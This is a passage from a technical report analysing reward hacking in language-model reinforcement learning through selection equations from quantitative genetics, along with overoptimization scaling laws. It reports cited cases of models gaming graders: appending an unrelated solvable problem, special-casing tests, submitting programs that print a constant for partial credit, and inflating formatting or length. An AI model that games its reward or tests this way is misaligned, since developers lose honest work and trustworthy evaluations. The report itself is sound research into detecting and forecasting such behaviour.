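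Another exploit in the same study was all-or-nothing. When the reward was the grader's verdict alone, with no rules about format, the model learned to append an unrelated problem that it could solve, and the grader judged that problem instead of the assigned one. With two of the three graders, the training reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 steps, while test accuracy fell to nearly zero.

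### A ramp made of stairs

Each of these graded exploits advances in discrete units: a test, a rubric item, a solution step. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, give an identity that makes the connection to pass-or-fail rewards exact. They studied competitive programming, where a brute-force program may pass the small tests but run too slowly on large ones. For a program $y$, they defined a family of pass-or-fail rewards:

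$$R_k(y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y \text{ passes every test with input length below } 10^k \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $k$ runs from 2 to 6, and a sixth reward, $R_\infty$, requires the program to pass every test. The thresholds are nested, since a program that passes every test below 10,000 necessarily passes every test below 1,000. Their partial-credit reward gives a sixth for each threshold passed, so it is the average of the six:

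$$R_{\text{shape}}(y) = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k} R_k(y)$$

A program that copes with inputs up to 10,000 but no further passes three thresholds and earns one half.

Zheng and colleagues used Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, so a rollout's advantage under the partial-credit reward is the average of its six pass-or-fail advantages, one for each threshold. A threshold that all the rollouts pass, or all fail, contributes nothing. If the rollouts fall on both sides of only one threshold at a time, the policy should climb through a series of small sweeps, each resembling the spread of a discrete variant. If they fall on both sides of several thresholds at once, the sweeps overlap and the average level can rise smoothly.

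Zheng and colleagues derived a similar result for idealized training with a KL penalty, where the best policy under the partial-credit reward is a normalized geometric mean of the six best pass-or-fail policies. They concluded that partial credit recombines the same test results without adding information. They also tried a continuous score based on the size of the smallest input a program failed, which led to the same trade-off between slow programs and wrong ones.

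Partial credit need not rise in equal steps. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) gives a program 0.2 for valid syntax, 0.4 if it also runs without an error and 0.6 if it also prints anything, then divides the remaining 0.4 among the tests. With ten tests, a program that prints something useless scores 0.6, fifteen times the 0.04 that passing one more test adds.

Models do exploit large steps of this kind. In *Agnostics* (2025), a four-billion-parameter model learned to write Lua programs. Two runs gave a partial reward of 0.2 to programs that ran without an error but produced the wrong output. The models from these runs often announced a "draft" answer and submitted a program that ignored the problem, such as one that printed "0". They solved 13.3% and 15.6% of the held-out competition problems, compared with 24.8% for a model trained without partial credit. A program that prints a constant earns the full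 0.2, so partial credit created an all-or-nothing exploit here.

Whether a reward is effectively continuous therefore depends on the size of its steps relative to sampling noise, the variation in scores unrelated to the exploit. Suppose honest scores in the ten-test example have a standard deviation of 0.2, and half of a group of eight rollouts special-case one extra test. The difference between the two halves has a standard error of 0.14, so the extra tenth is too small to distinguish from noise in one group. It would become clear only over many groups, with the standard error falling to 0.02 after 50. The policy would shift slightly at each update, as it would under a continuous reward. By contrast, the cheat worth six tenths exceeds four standard errors in a single group.

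Randomness in grading can also make a pass-or-fail reward rise gradually. Suppose a grader picks three of the ten tests at random and requires a program to pass all three. A program that can pass seven of the ten succeeds 29% of the time, one that can pass eight 47%, and one that can pass nine 70%. Each verdict is still pass or fail, but each further special-cased test raises the average reward. Whether scoring is graded therefore depends on the average score a response would get, and counting the possible verdicts can mislead.

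### Wolves with rifles

A policy may be unable to reach a higher reward even when one exists. In a forum debate about AI safety, a critic of arguments from selection pointed out that no series of mutations leads to wolves with sniper rifles, even though such wolves would outcompete others. A gunsmith who understands natural selection but not biology might miss this and expect wolves to evolve rifles eventually. The critic also imagined a game-playing system that could trigger a glitch worth an enormous reward by making 300 exact moves. Training updates the policy only on games it has played, so a reward it never collects has no effect.

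Partial credit answers the objection only if it rewards stages the policy already reaches now and then. Suppose the policy makes each of the 300 correct moves with a probability of one half. It then makes all 300 about once in $10^{90}$ games. If the game instead gave a thirtieth of the reward after every ten correct moves, the policy would earn its first reward about once in 1,000 games. That is only a little rarer than "Tuesday", which spread even though it was the rarest of the planted keywords. Once the policy had learned the first ten moves, it would find the next ten just as easily. Giving half of the reward after 150 moves would also be partial credit, but the policy would reach that point only about once in $10^{45}$ games.

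Real programming problems have such gaps. In one that Zheng and colleagues describe, the program must find the largest $n$-digit palindrome divisible by a given number. The obvious method is to try palindromes from the largest down, which works when $n$ is small. At 100,000 digits it timed out, and so did a version with a faster divisibility check. A model trained on the full set of tests then switched to a method that tracks remainders, which finished in about half a second. Giving credit for larger inputs doesn't create a workable method halfway between trying palindromes and tracking remainders.

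Evolution may be more constrained than training. A commenter in the forum discussion *why mesa optimization is less likely under gradient descent* argues that natural selection changes one thing at a time, so each change must be useful by itself to spread. Gradient descent adjusts many parameters together and might assemble parts that are useful only in combination. A reply objects that a single mutation can also have many effects. The spillover between similar responses described by Shang and colleagues could also carry a policy across a small gap, but some rollout still has to earn a reward to start the process.

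The critic of selection arguments allowed that if the individuals under selection already vary in a trait, some mechanism for changing it must exist, even if nobody knows what it is. This suggests checking how much rollouts vary in their use of an exploit before predicting drift. If some special-case no tests and others one, two or three, the policy can drift to three. Whether it can reach six depends on whether rollouts with four begin to appear as the average rises. If they don't, the drift stops at three, and the partial credit already earned may help to hold the policy there.

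## How a graded exploit shifts: the equations of selection on a trait

When rollouts differ in how many tests they special-case, partial credit favours the ones that special-case more, so the average number of special-cased tests should rise. Plant and animal breeders have long needed to know how fast such an average moves and what stops it. Their equations apply exactly to an idealized policy, but real training differs from it in several ways.

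### Many small effects

In the early 1900s, geneticists disagreed about where traits like height come from. As *GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways* recounts, the Mendelians studied distinct forms produced by single genes, while the biometricians thought that Mendel's genetics could not explain continuous traits. Ronald Fisher largely settled the dispute in 1918 by showing that many genes with small effects add up to a nearly continuous trait. *Gregor Mendel's legacy in quantitative genetics* gives the example of a gene that adds 5 to the trait in a quarter of individuals, subtracts 5 in another quarter and has no effect in the rest. Ten such genes give 21 possible totals. A hundred give 201, and the population's totals form a bell curve around the middle.

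The infinitesimal model extends this to the limit of infinitely many genes, each with a vanishingly small effect. Barton (2022) explains in *The infinitesimal model with dominance* that the genetic values of a couple's offspring follow a normal distribution around the parents' average, with a variance that does not depend on how tall or short the parents are. With a finite number $M$ of genes, the model's error is of order $1/\sqrt{M}$.

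In such a population, selection can move the average a long way while hardly changing how common any one variant is. Suppose 100 variants each occur independently in half of all individuals, and each adds one unit to the trait. The average is 50 and the standard deviation is 5. To raise the average by one standard deviation, each variant only has to go from 50% to 55%. With 10,000 variants, 50.5% would be enough. The variance barely falls, so selection has almost as much variation to act on as before, whereas a sweep uses up all of its variance.

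### Three equations for a moving average

The oldest of the three is the breeder's equation, which Houchmandzadeh (2013), in *Response to Selection for continuous traits*, credits to a 1943 work by Lush:

$$R = h^2 S$$

Here the selection differential $S$ is the average of the selected parents minus the average of the whole population, and the response $R$ is the average of their offspring minus that same population average. The heritability $h^2$ is the share of the trait's variance that comes from the additive effects of genes. If a field of plants averages 100 cm, the farmer keeps seed from plants averaging 110 cm, and the heritability is 0.4, the next crop should average 104 cm. The other 6 cm of the parents' advantage came from soil, light and luck, which seeds do not pass on.

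In the 1970s Russell Lande extended the idea to several traits at once. Ridenhour (2026), in *Stability of equilibria in discrete-time modified-gradient systems and the multivariate breeder's equation*, gives Lande's equation as

$$\Delta\bar{z} = G\,\nabla \ln \bar{W}$$

where $\bar{z}$ is the list of trait averages, $\Delta\bar{z}$ their change in one generation and $\bar{W}$ the population's mean fitness. The selection gradient $\nabla \ln \bar{W}$ records how steeply the logarithm of mean fitness rises with each average. The matrix $G$ contains the genetic variance of each trait on its diagonal and the genetic covariance of each pair of traits elsewhere. With a single trait, the response is simply the genetic variance times the slope.

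George Price's equation, from 1970, is more general. Let type $i$ make up a share $q_i$ of the population, with trait value $z_i$ and relative fitness $w_i$, scaled so that the average fitness is 1. After selection its share is $w_i q_i$, and its trait value may have changed by $\Delta z_i$. Subtracting the old average from the new one gives

$$\Delta\bar{z} = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)$$

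The covariance is the effect of selection: the average rises if types with more of the trait leave more descendants. The other term, transmission, covers any tendency of offspring to differ from their parents. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, derives the equation from the definition of an average alone. Vanchurin (2026), in *Geometric framework for biological evolution*, derives Lande's equation from Price's with two approximations. The first is that offspring resemble their parents on average, which removes the transmission term, and the second is that fitness is close to a straight line over the range of traits present.

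### The same equations for a policy

Now let $z(y)$ be any measurable trait of a response $y$, such as its length or the number of tests it special-cases, and let $r(y)$ be its proxy reward. Consider idealized training that multiplies each response's probability by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales:

$$\pi_\beta(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z(\beta)}$$

$Z(\beta)$ makes the probabilities sum to one, and $\beta$ measures how much selection the policy has undergone. The best possible policy under a KL penalty has exactly this form, with $\beta$ equal to one divided by the penalty's coefficient. (The coefficient itself was called $\beta$ in the discussion of Mroueh's formula.) Differentiating the average of $z$ with respect to $\beta$ gives

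$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\,\mathrm{E}_\beta[z] = \mathrm{E}_\beta[zr] - \mathrm{E}_\beta[z]\,\mathrm{E}_\beta[r] = \mathrm{Cov}_\beta(z, r)$$

So the average of any trait moves at a rate equal to its covariance with the reward under the current policy. This covariance is taken across responses to the same prompt, then averaged over prompts. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a matching formula for the total change, and *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies the covariance as the selection term of the Price equation.

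The transmission term is zero because, as Soubki and colleagues point out, a given response has the same trait whichever version of the model produced it. For example, a program with three special-cased tests always has three. In the breeder's terms, the heritability is 1. Asexual organisms are the closest biological case because they pass on the whole genome nearly intact. As Grimmer notes, selection therefore acts on all of their genetic variance, not just the part that adds up gene by gene.

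If $z$ is 1 when an all-or-nothing exploit is present and 0 otherwise, its covariance with the reward is $s\,p(1-p)$, and the identity becomes the replicator equation. A sweep and a drift therefore follow the same law but start with different amounts of variance.

Suppose the lengths of a model's answers follow a bell curve with a variance of 4, so the standard deviation is two sentences, and each extra sentence earns 0.05. The covariance between length and reward is 0.05 × 4, or 0.2, so the average answer grows by 0.2 sentences per unit of $\beta$. Multiplying a bell curve by an exponential shifts it without changing its width, so the variance stays at 4 and the growth rate is 0.2 from the start. By $\beta = 10$ the average answer is two sentences longer. An all-or-nothing exploit that earns 0.1, as much as one standard deviation of length, and starts in 0.1% of rollouts has reached only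 0.27% by then, and it needs a $\beta$ of about 69 to reach half.

Partial credit alone does not remove the wait. Suppose a program can special-case any of six tests, each earning 0.1, and has an independent 1% chance of special-casing each one. The number of special-cased tests has a variance of 0.06, so its average at first rises by 0.006 per unit of $\beta$ and does not reach three until $\beta$ is about 46. If the chance started at 20%, the average would at first rise sixteen times as fast and would reach three when $\beta$ is about 14.

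### Dividing out the size of the reward

With GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, $\sigma_r$, a small reweighting step of size $\eta$ shifts the average by

$$\Delta\bar{z} \approx \eta\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(z, r)}{\sigma_r} = \eta\,\rho\,\sigma_z$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between trait and reward and $\sigma_z$ is the trait's standard deviation. The size of the reward has dropped out. If length is the only thing that varies the score, $\rho$ is 1, and the average grows by $2\eta$ sentences per step whether a sentence earns 0.05 or 0.005.

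As with all-or-nothing exploits, the cancellation fails once honest differences between responses also affect the scores. If these differences add a standard deviation of 0.2, the shift is about $0.9\eta$ for a reward of 0.05 per sentence and $0.1\eta$ for 0.005. Under GRPO, multiplying only the exploit's reward by ten can therefore change the shift a lot, though multiplying the whole reward by ten has no effect.

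### A test on headers, lists and length

Wang and colleagues tested whether the covariance works as a forecast. They started with six 1.7-billion-parameter policies already trained against a reward model, then retrained the reward model to give higher or lower scores for headers and bold text, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources. Before each run, they sampled 16 responses to each of 200 prompts, scored them with the old and new reward models, and calculated how each feature covaried with the change in score.

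Of the forecasts for these four features, 20 had the same sign for all six policies, and all 20 were right after 200 steps. The covariance also explained 82% of the change in headers, list markers and length, relative to runs with an unedited reward. These figures leave out two of the eight edited reward models, under which many responses grew until they hit the length limit. Including them changes the 82% to 83%. In a further batch using GRPO, with rewards divided by their standard deviation as above, the forecasts got all 22 stable directions right and explained 75% of the change.

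A rival forecast did worse. Wang and colleagues measured each feature's effect on the score by deleting the feature from a response, then multiplied the changes in these effects by the features' covariance matrix. This has the same form as Lande's equation, and it explained 50%. Nearly all the gap was in length, where it explained 7% and the covariance explained 84%. Length had no measured effect of its own, since nobody can delete the length of an answer and leave the rest unchanged. Lande's gradient normally comes from regressing fitness on all the traits, including length, which would have given the same answer as the covariance. For reward hacking, this probably means that measuring the effects of a list of suspected exploits can miss a large shift that comparing whole scores would detect.

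Another set of runs used a higher reward for headers and list markers and tracked the policies for 400 steps. Formatting rose by 0.12 to 0.15 elements per step over the first 30 steps, whatever the strength of the KL penalty, then levelled off at about four to seven elements above the comparison runs. A sweep would start slowly and then speed up. But these responses already contained about 32 formatting elements each, so there was plenty of variation from the start.

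A KL penalty should produce some levelling off, because its pull grows with distance from the starting policy. The constant speed in the bell-curve example applies to training without that pull. In theory, quadrupling the penalty's coefficient should have cut the final rise to a quarter, but it cut the rise only to about half. Wang and colleagues suggest that training contains an additional, implicit pull toward the starting policy.

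### When quality moves too

Breeders who select for one trait usually change others. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness alone, and Soubki and colleagues note that within a few generations the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails. Such changes are called correlated responses, and in Lande's equation they come from the off-diagonal entries of $G$.

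Replacing $z$ with the true reward $g$ shows that a policy's average quality changes at the rate $\mathrm{Cov}(g, r)$, so training lowers quality whenever quality covaries negatively with the proxy reward. Suppose that length has a variance of 4 and quality a variance of 1, their covariance is −0.6, and the grader gives a reward of 0.05 per sentence and none for quality directly. Length then rises by 0.2 per unit of $\beta$ and quality falls by 0.03. If the grader also gives 0.1 per unit of quality, quality rises by 0.07 instead, and length still rises by 0.14. Quality still falls if this direct reward is below 0.03 per unit. An exploit can therefore grow steadily while quality improves, as long as the grader rewards quality enough.

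The same formula distinguishes flaws that a grader rewards from flaws it overlooks. If answers with and without a flaw score the same on average, the covariance is zero and reweighting does not change how common the flaw is. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), an earlier study from the same group as the forecasting experiment, policies learned to supply whatever each reward model scored highly but could not verify, such as made-up details. Sycophancy, which the reward model merely failed to detect, persisted without growing.

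Correlated responses are harder to forecast than direct ones. Headers and list markers tend to occur together, and when Wang and colleagues increased the reward for headers, list markers also rose early in training, by 0.27 standard deviations. Increasing the reward for list markers should then have raised headers too, but headers fell by 0.12 standard deviations. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the two being substitutes under the reward model, so that another header added less reward to a response already full of lists. Both side effects had faded by step 200.

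Their forecasts of quality also stopped holding sooner. They used two stronger reward models to stand in for true quality and measured how far the proxy score exceeded it. Over steps 20 to 30, the covariance predicted the ranking of the edited reward models by their effect on this gap, with a rank correlation of 0.94. By steps 160 to 200, the correlation was −0.77, even though the forecasts for formatting and length still held. When they replaced the reward model with one of three independently trained ones instead of editing it, the early ranking lasted.

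### Variation that grows, shrinks or runs out

The variance stays constant for a bell curve but not in general. If the reward is $b$ per unit of the trait, the variance under exact reweighting changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\,\mathrm{Var}_\beta(z) = b\,\mathrm{E}_\beta\big[(z - \bar{z})^3\big]$$

Apart from $b$, the expression on the right is positive when the distribution has a long upper tail and negative when it has a long lower one. When most programs special-case nothing and a few special-case several tests, the variance grows and the drift accelerates. In the example that started at 1%, the variance grows about 25-fold by the time the average reaches three. As programs approach the limit of six, the lower tail becomes the longer one and the drift slows. Breeders also have to account for a changing variance. Houchmandzadeh notes that selection itself pushes a population away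 from the bell curve, and that the breeder's equation then needs a further equation for the variance, another for the skew, and so on without end.

Even so, artificial selection produces steady responses for hundreds of generations in large populations. According to *The "New Synthesis"*, most of this response comes from initial variation, which recombination reshuffles into genotypes that no individual originally had. In the population with 100 variants, the best of a thousand individuals would probably carry about 66. Reweighting those thousand could never raise the average above that number, but sexual reproduction could raise it much further by combining variants from different parents.

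GRPO has no recombination step that joins part of one program to part of another. But the policy writes each new program token by token, so if training makes two separate tricks more common, later programs can contain both. This has some of the same effect as recombination, but it cannot bring back a choice that the policy has almost stopped making.

Training also tends to reduce a policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its responses are. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, list sharpening toward typical outputs among the changes that GRPO causes regardless of what the grader prefers. Wang and colleagues saw a related decline in policies trained for 400 steps on a copy of the original reward model. In the runs with the strongest KL penalty, the covariance between formatting and an increased reward for it fell to about two thirds of its initial value.

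The covariance identity still holds, because it always uses the current distribution, but the exploit no longer shifts at a constant speed. A graded exploit with plenty of initial variation should slow down as the variation runs out, and one that starts rare can speed up before it slows.

### Payments that change along the way

Reward may not rise linearly with a trait, and traits that are correlated early in training may not be later. Shapira and colleagues show that even the direction of a shift can depend on $\beta$. If flattering answers usually score below honest ones but a few score extremely high, weak selection can reduce flattery and strong selection can increase it, because the exponential gives more weight to the top scores as $\beta$ grows.

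Wang and colleagues also found reversals during training. They lowered the reward for formatting, trained for 400 steps, and measured the covariance again. With a KL coefficient of 0.02, the incentive to remove formatting had doubled. With a coefficient of 0.005, it had changed sign, so the edited reward model now favoured formatting relative to the original, and they do not know why.

Large steps can also overshoot when the reward has a peak, as it would if a grader marked down very long answers. In the simplest case, which Ridenhour works out, each generation multiplies the distance from the peak by 1 minus the product of the genetic variance and the curvature. The average overshoots the peak when this product is above 1, and each overshoot is bigger than the last when it is above 2. Biologists also know that $G$ itself evolves.

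Soubki and colleagues describe Lande's approach as one way to turn the Price equation into a forecast, by adding assumptions about how its quantities will behave. Wang and colleagues' evidence suggests that assuming a constant covariance works for a couple of hundred steps with formatting and length, but for as few as 30 with quality. They recommend measuring the covariance again at a later checkpoint.

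### Gradient steps are not reweighting

The Price equation holds for any training algorithm if $w$ is the factor by which a response's probability actually changed. Soubki and colleagues calculated $w$ from successive versions of a model during GRPO training on arithmetic problems and followed 15 of its internal features. The covariance had a correlation of 0.98 with the change measured at each step. Whether $w$ follows the reward is still uncertain, because all responses share one set of parameters.

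Kim and Choi show that a trait can shift without appearing in any rollout. Their models wrote lists of made-up words or numbers, and a judge with an assigned favourite animal scored them. The lists could not include the animals' names. In 17 of 46 valid combinations of model, judge, list type and animals, the model's own preference shifted toward the judge's animal, compared with a run whose judge preferred a different one. The shifts were small, but plain reweighting could not explain them, because it can only favour some lists over others.

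The usual derivation of the policy gradient, as in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), shows what replaces the covariance. The gradient of the average reward is $\mathrm{E}[r\,\nabla\log\pi]$, and the same rule gives the gradient of any average trait. For a small step, the trait's shift is $\eta$ times the product of the two gradients:

$$\Delta\bar{z} \approx \eta\,\mathrm{E}_{y,y'}\big[(z(y) - \bar{z})\,(r(y') - \bar{r})\,K(y, y')\big]$$

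Here $y$ and $y'$ are independent samples from the policy, and $K(y, y') = \nabla\log\pi(y)\cdot\nabla\log\pi(y')$ measures how much reinforcing $y'$ also makes $y$ more likely. If reinforcing a response affected only that response, with a strength inversely proportional to its probability, the formula would reduce to $\mathrm{Cov}(z, r)$.

By this report's own reasoning, if the reward is a constant plus $b$ per unit of the trait and $b$ is positive, a small plain-gradient step never reduces the exploit, whatever $K$ is. This is because the gradient of the reward is $b$ times the gradient of the trait, so their product cannot be negative. The speed is less certain. For a policy that draws $z$ from a bell curve of fixed width and can adjust only the centre, the average still starts moving at once and at constant speed, but that speed is $\eta b$ per step and does not depend on the variance.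 When the reward has other ingredients, spillover from them can outweigh the reward for the exploit and reverse the direction of the shift.

The optimizer adds a further distortion, because language-model training commonly uses Adam or its variant AdamW, which rescale each parameter's gradient separately and add momentum from earlier steps. Kim and Choi therefore use their covariance to diagnose the first step, not to predict the whole run. Grimmer found that Adam's momentum must be modified before it matches any process in natural selection.

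In Wang and colleagues' runs, these distortions did not make any feature respond far more strongly than another to the same covariance. After 200 steps, the ratio of shift to covariance was 47 for headers, 41 for list markers and 49 for length. The ideal policy for their KL penalty would have shifted each feature by about 200 times its covariance. The runs covered roughly a quarter of that distance, but the features shifted in nearly the proportions that reweighting predicts.

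## Overoptimization curves read as a response to selection

Suppose a grader rewards a trait, such as length, that can improve answers up to a point and then make them worse. As training increases the trait, quality should rise and then fall. Models optimized against learned reward models often follow this pattern. Researchers call the falling part overoptimization, because the proxy reward keeps improving while the true reward gets worse. The published curves are smooth, but this is weaker evidence of drift than it looks. A single drifting trait reproduces one of the two standard formulas for the curves exactly, and a collection of all-or-nothing exploits comes very close to the same formula.

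### The gold-model experiments

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) contains the classic measurements. Because human judgments are expensive to collect in bulk, Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

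They did this in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which involves no training. The model writes $n$ answers to a prompt, and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they fitted these formulas to the gain in gold score:

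$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Each method has its own fitted constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the strength of selection in the trait equations. The slope is zero at the peak, which is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-$n$ and $d = \exp(\alpha/\beta - 1)$ for reinforcement learning. The gain returns to zero at twice the peak distance for best-of-$n$ and at about 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning.

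Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then confirmed that it held up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so the gold score declined more gently. A KL penalty acted like stopping early, because it left the policy at an earlier point on the same curve.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) found similar curves with openly available models. They also trained five proxies on the same data with different random seeds and gave each answer the lowest of the five scores. This removed the decline for best-of-$n$ up to 12,500 answers, even when a quarter of the preference labels were wrong. With PPO, removing the decline also required a small KL penalty. Much of the decline was therefore probably due to errors specific to one proxy, although we can't tell from this whether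 the exploits came in degrees.

### Best-of-n as truncation selection

Keeping seed only from the tallest plants is an example of what breeders call truncation selection. Best-of-$n$ does the same with one survivor from each group of $n$. If proxy scores follow a bell curve, the survivor's average advantage depends only on $n$:

| $n$ | Average score of the best, in standard deviations above the mean | KL divergence, $\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$ | $d$ | $\sqrt{2}\,d$ |
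|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 1.67 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 2.69 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 3.44 |

Returns diminish quickly. Going from 10 answers to 100 adds about one standard deviation, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds about three quarters of one.

The divergence formula is the usual one, but *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that it is only an upper bound on the true divergence. For example, a model that always gives the same answer still gives it under best-of-1,000, so the true divergence is zero. The formula is accurate when repeated answers are rare.

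Some of the survivor's advantage is luck. If the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves, Gao and colleagues show that the expected gain in true reward is the gain in proxy score times

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

This fraction has the same form as the heritability in the breeder's equation, with grading noise in place of soil and weather. If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real. Noise of this kind slows improvement but never reverses it, so it cannot explain the decline. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. In their example, a proxy learns from short answers that longer is better, and keeps rewarding length after it stops helping.

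### A parabola from a single trait

The length example can be made exact. What follows is this report's own derivation, using the idealized reweighting from the trait equations.

Let $z$ be a trait that follows a bell curve with variance $\sigma^2$, measured from its starting average, and let the proxy reward rise by a fixed amount per unit of $z$. Reweighting then shifts the whole bell curve up by some distance $m$. The KL divergence between the old and new curves is $m^2/2\sigma^2$, and because the reweighting depends only on $z$, this is also the divergence of the whole policy. Its square root is $d$, so

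$$m = \sqrt{2}\,\sigma d$$

Now let the true reward be $az - cz^2$, with $a$ and $c$ positive, so that more of the trait helps at first and eventually hurts. Its average changes by $am - cm^2$, since the spread around the average costs the same before and after. Substituting for $m$ gives

$$R(d) = \sqrt{2}\,\sigma a\,d - 2\sigma^2 c\,d^2 = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad \alpha = \sqrt{2}\,\sigma a, \quad \beta = 2\sigma^2 c$$

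Gao and colleagues fitted this same form to best-of-$n$. The constant $\alpha$ depends on how useful the trait is at the start, and $\beta$ on how quickly it becomes harmful.

For example, suppose answer lengths have a standard deviation of two sentences, $a$ is 0.06 and $c$ is 0.01. True reward peaks when the average answer has grown by three sentences, at $d \approx 1.06$, and returns to its starting value at an increase of six sentences. Doubling the standard deviation would halve the value of $d$ at the peak without raising the peak. The average length rises steadily before and after the peak, so overoptimization can begin without any new behaviour appearing.

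The derivation is approximate for best-of-$n$. In the table, the best answer's average score is 91% to 94% of $\sqrt{2}\,d$. Unlike reweighting, choosing a winner also narrows the spread of the trait.

### The formula for reinforcement learning

Reweighting is an idealization of reinforcement learning, but Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs fitted the other formula, $d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$. The trait model cannot produce that formula, because its slope at $d = 0$ is finite, at $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma a$, while the formula's slope there is infinite.

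Gao and colleagues doubt that their formula holds near zero, and they tried alternatives, including $d(\alpha - \beta d^{\gamma})$, which is a parabola when $\gamma$ is 1. The best fits had small values of $\gamma$, so the curves' departure from a parabola is probably not just an artefact of the formula they chose.

Reinforcement learning also differs from exponential reweighting in efficiency. For a given KL divergence, exponential reweighting raises the average proxy reward as much as possible, so it should do at least as well as best-of-$n$. In the experiments, reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same gain, so the policy must have changed in many ways that had little effect on its score. If these changes had always made up the same share of the divergence, the curve would still be a parabola, but a stretched one. The share may have grown during training,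 or several traits may have moved at different rates, but the curves aren't enough to tell which.

Other results fit the trait model better. The two methods look much more alike when their gold scores are plotted against the proxy score instead of the divergence, although reinforcement learning peaks at a higher gold score. The trait model predicts this similarity because both scores depend only on how far the trait has moved. Without a penalty, the divergence grew roughly as the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the steps. A trait drifting at constant speed would produce this growth, but so would other steady changes in the policy.

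Overoptimization doesn't require a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studies DPO, IPO and SLiC, three methods that train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters learned to summarize forum posts, and GPT-4 compared their summaries with those in the dataset. As the models diverged further from the starting model, their win rate rose and then fell. When the constraint on divergence was weak, most runs peaked within the first quarter of one pass through the data.

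The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, but Rafailov and colleagues note that a quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the logarithm may be specific to some set-ups. They also tested a correction for length, which changed the curves but did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse. Length was evidently not the only trait involved, which is a reason to treat the single-trait model as a simplification.

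### How much true reward selection can gain

In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026), asked how the achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data as well as the divergence. In their model, each possible response has a true reward drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the starting policy knows nothing about these rewards. They proved that a policy with divergence $K$ can gain at most

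$$\sigma\sqrt{2K}$$

The proof uses a general inequality that limits the gain to $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$ for every positive $t$. Choosing $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$ minimizes this limit. Since $K = d^2$, the minimum is $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma d$, which is how far the bell curve moved in the trait model. A trait that drifts under ideal reweighting therefore moves as far as its divergence allows.

The preference data also limits the gain. A dataset of $M$ comparisons covers at most $2M$ responses, and the policy has no information about the rest. At best, it can pick the top response among those covered that suit the prompt. If a response suits a given prompt with probability $p$, the gain is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1 + 2pM)}$. With both limits, the gain scales roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend a divergence of about $\log(pM)$, since a smaller one misses possible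 gains and a larger one risks overoptimization.

They tested the dependence on $M$ with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on $M$ = 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They had 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score that each proxy could achieve. Across ten settings, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 94.7% to 99.2% of the variation in this peak score. If the gain were proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, the 500-fold increase in data would raise the gain by only 40%.

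The square root itself is less certain. For the smallest proxy with clean labels, a line in $\log M$ explained 99.0% of the variation and the square root explained 99.2%. With noisy labels, the line in $\log M$ fit slightly better than the square root. Each fit has only ten points. The experiments still give strong evidence for slow, roughly logarithmic growth, since a line in $M$ explained only 57% of the variation in the same clean-label setting.

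Aouad and colleagues conclude that optimizing a reward model is much like using noisy comparisons to pick the best of several independent Gaussian draws. The best of $j$ draws is about $\sqrt{2\log j}$ standard deviations above average when $j$ is large. This is close to the trait picture, in which harder selection finds slightly better responses and no single response accounts for the improvement. But the experiments used best-of-$n$ and an exponential reweighting of stored responses, so they do not test how a policy changes during training.

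Real scores also depart from the bell curve. In all four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, the gold scores had a longer tail below the average than above it. A similar shape in proxy scores could explain why Gao and colleagues' proxy scores curved slightly downward when plotted against $d$ under best-of-$n$. Gaussian scores would curve slightly upward.

### What a smooth curve can hide

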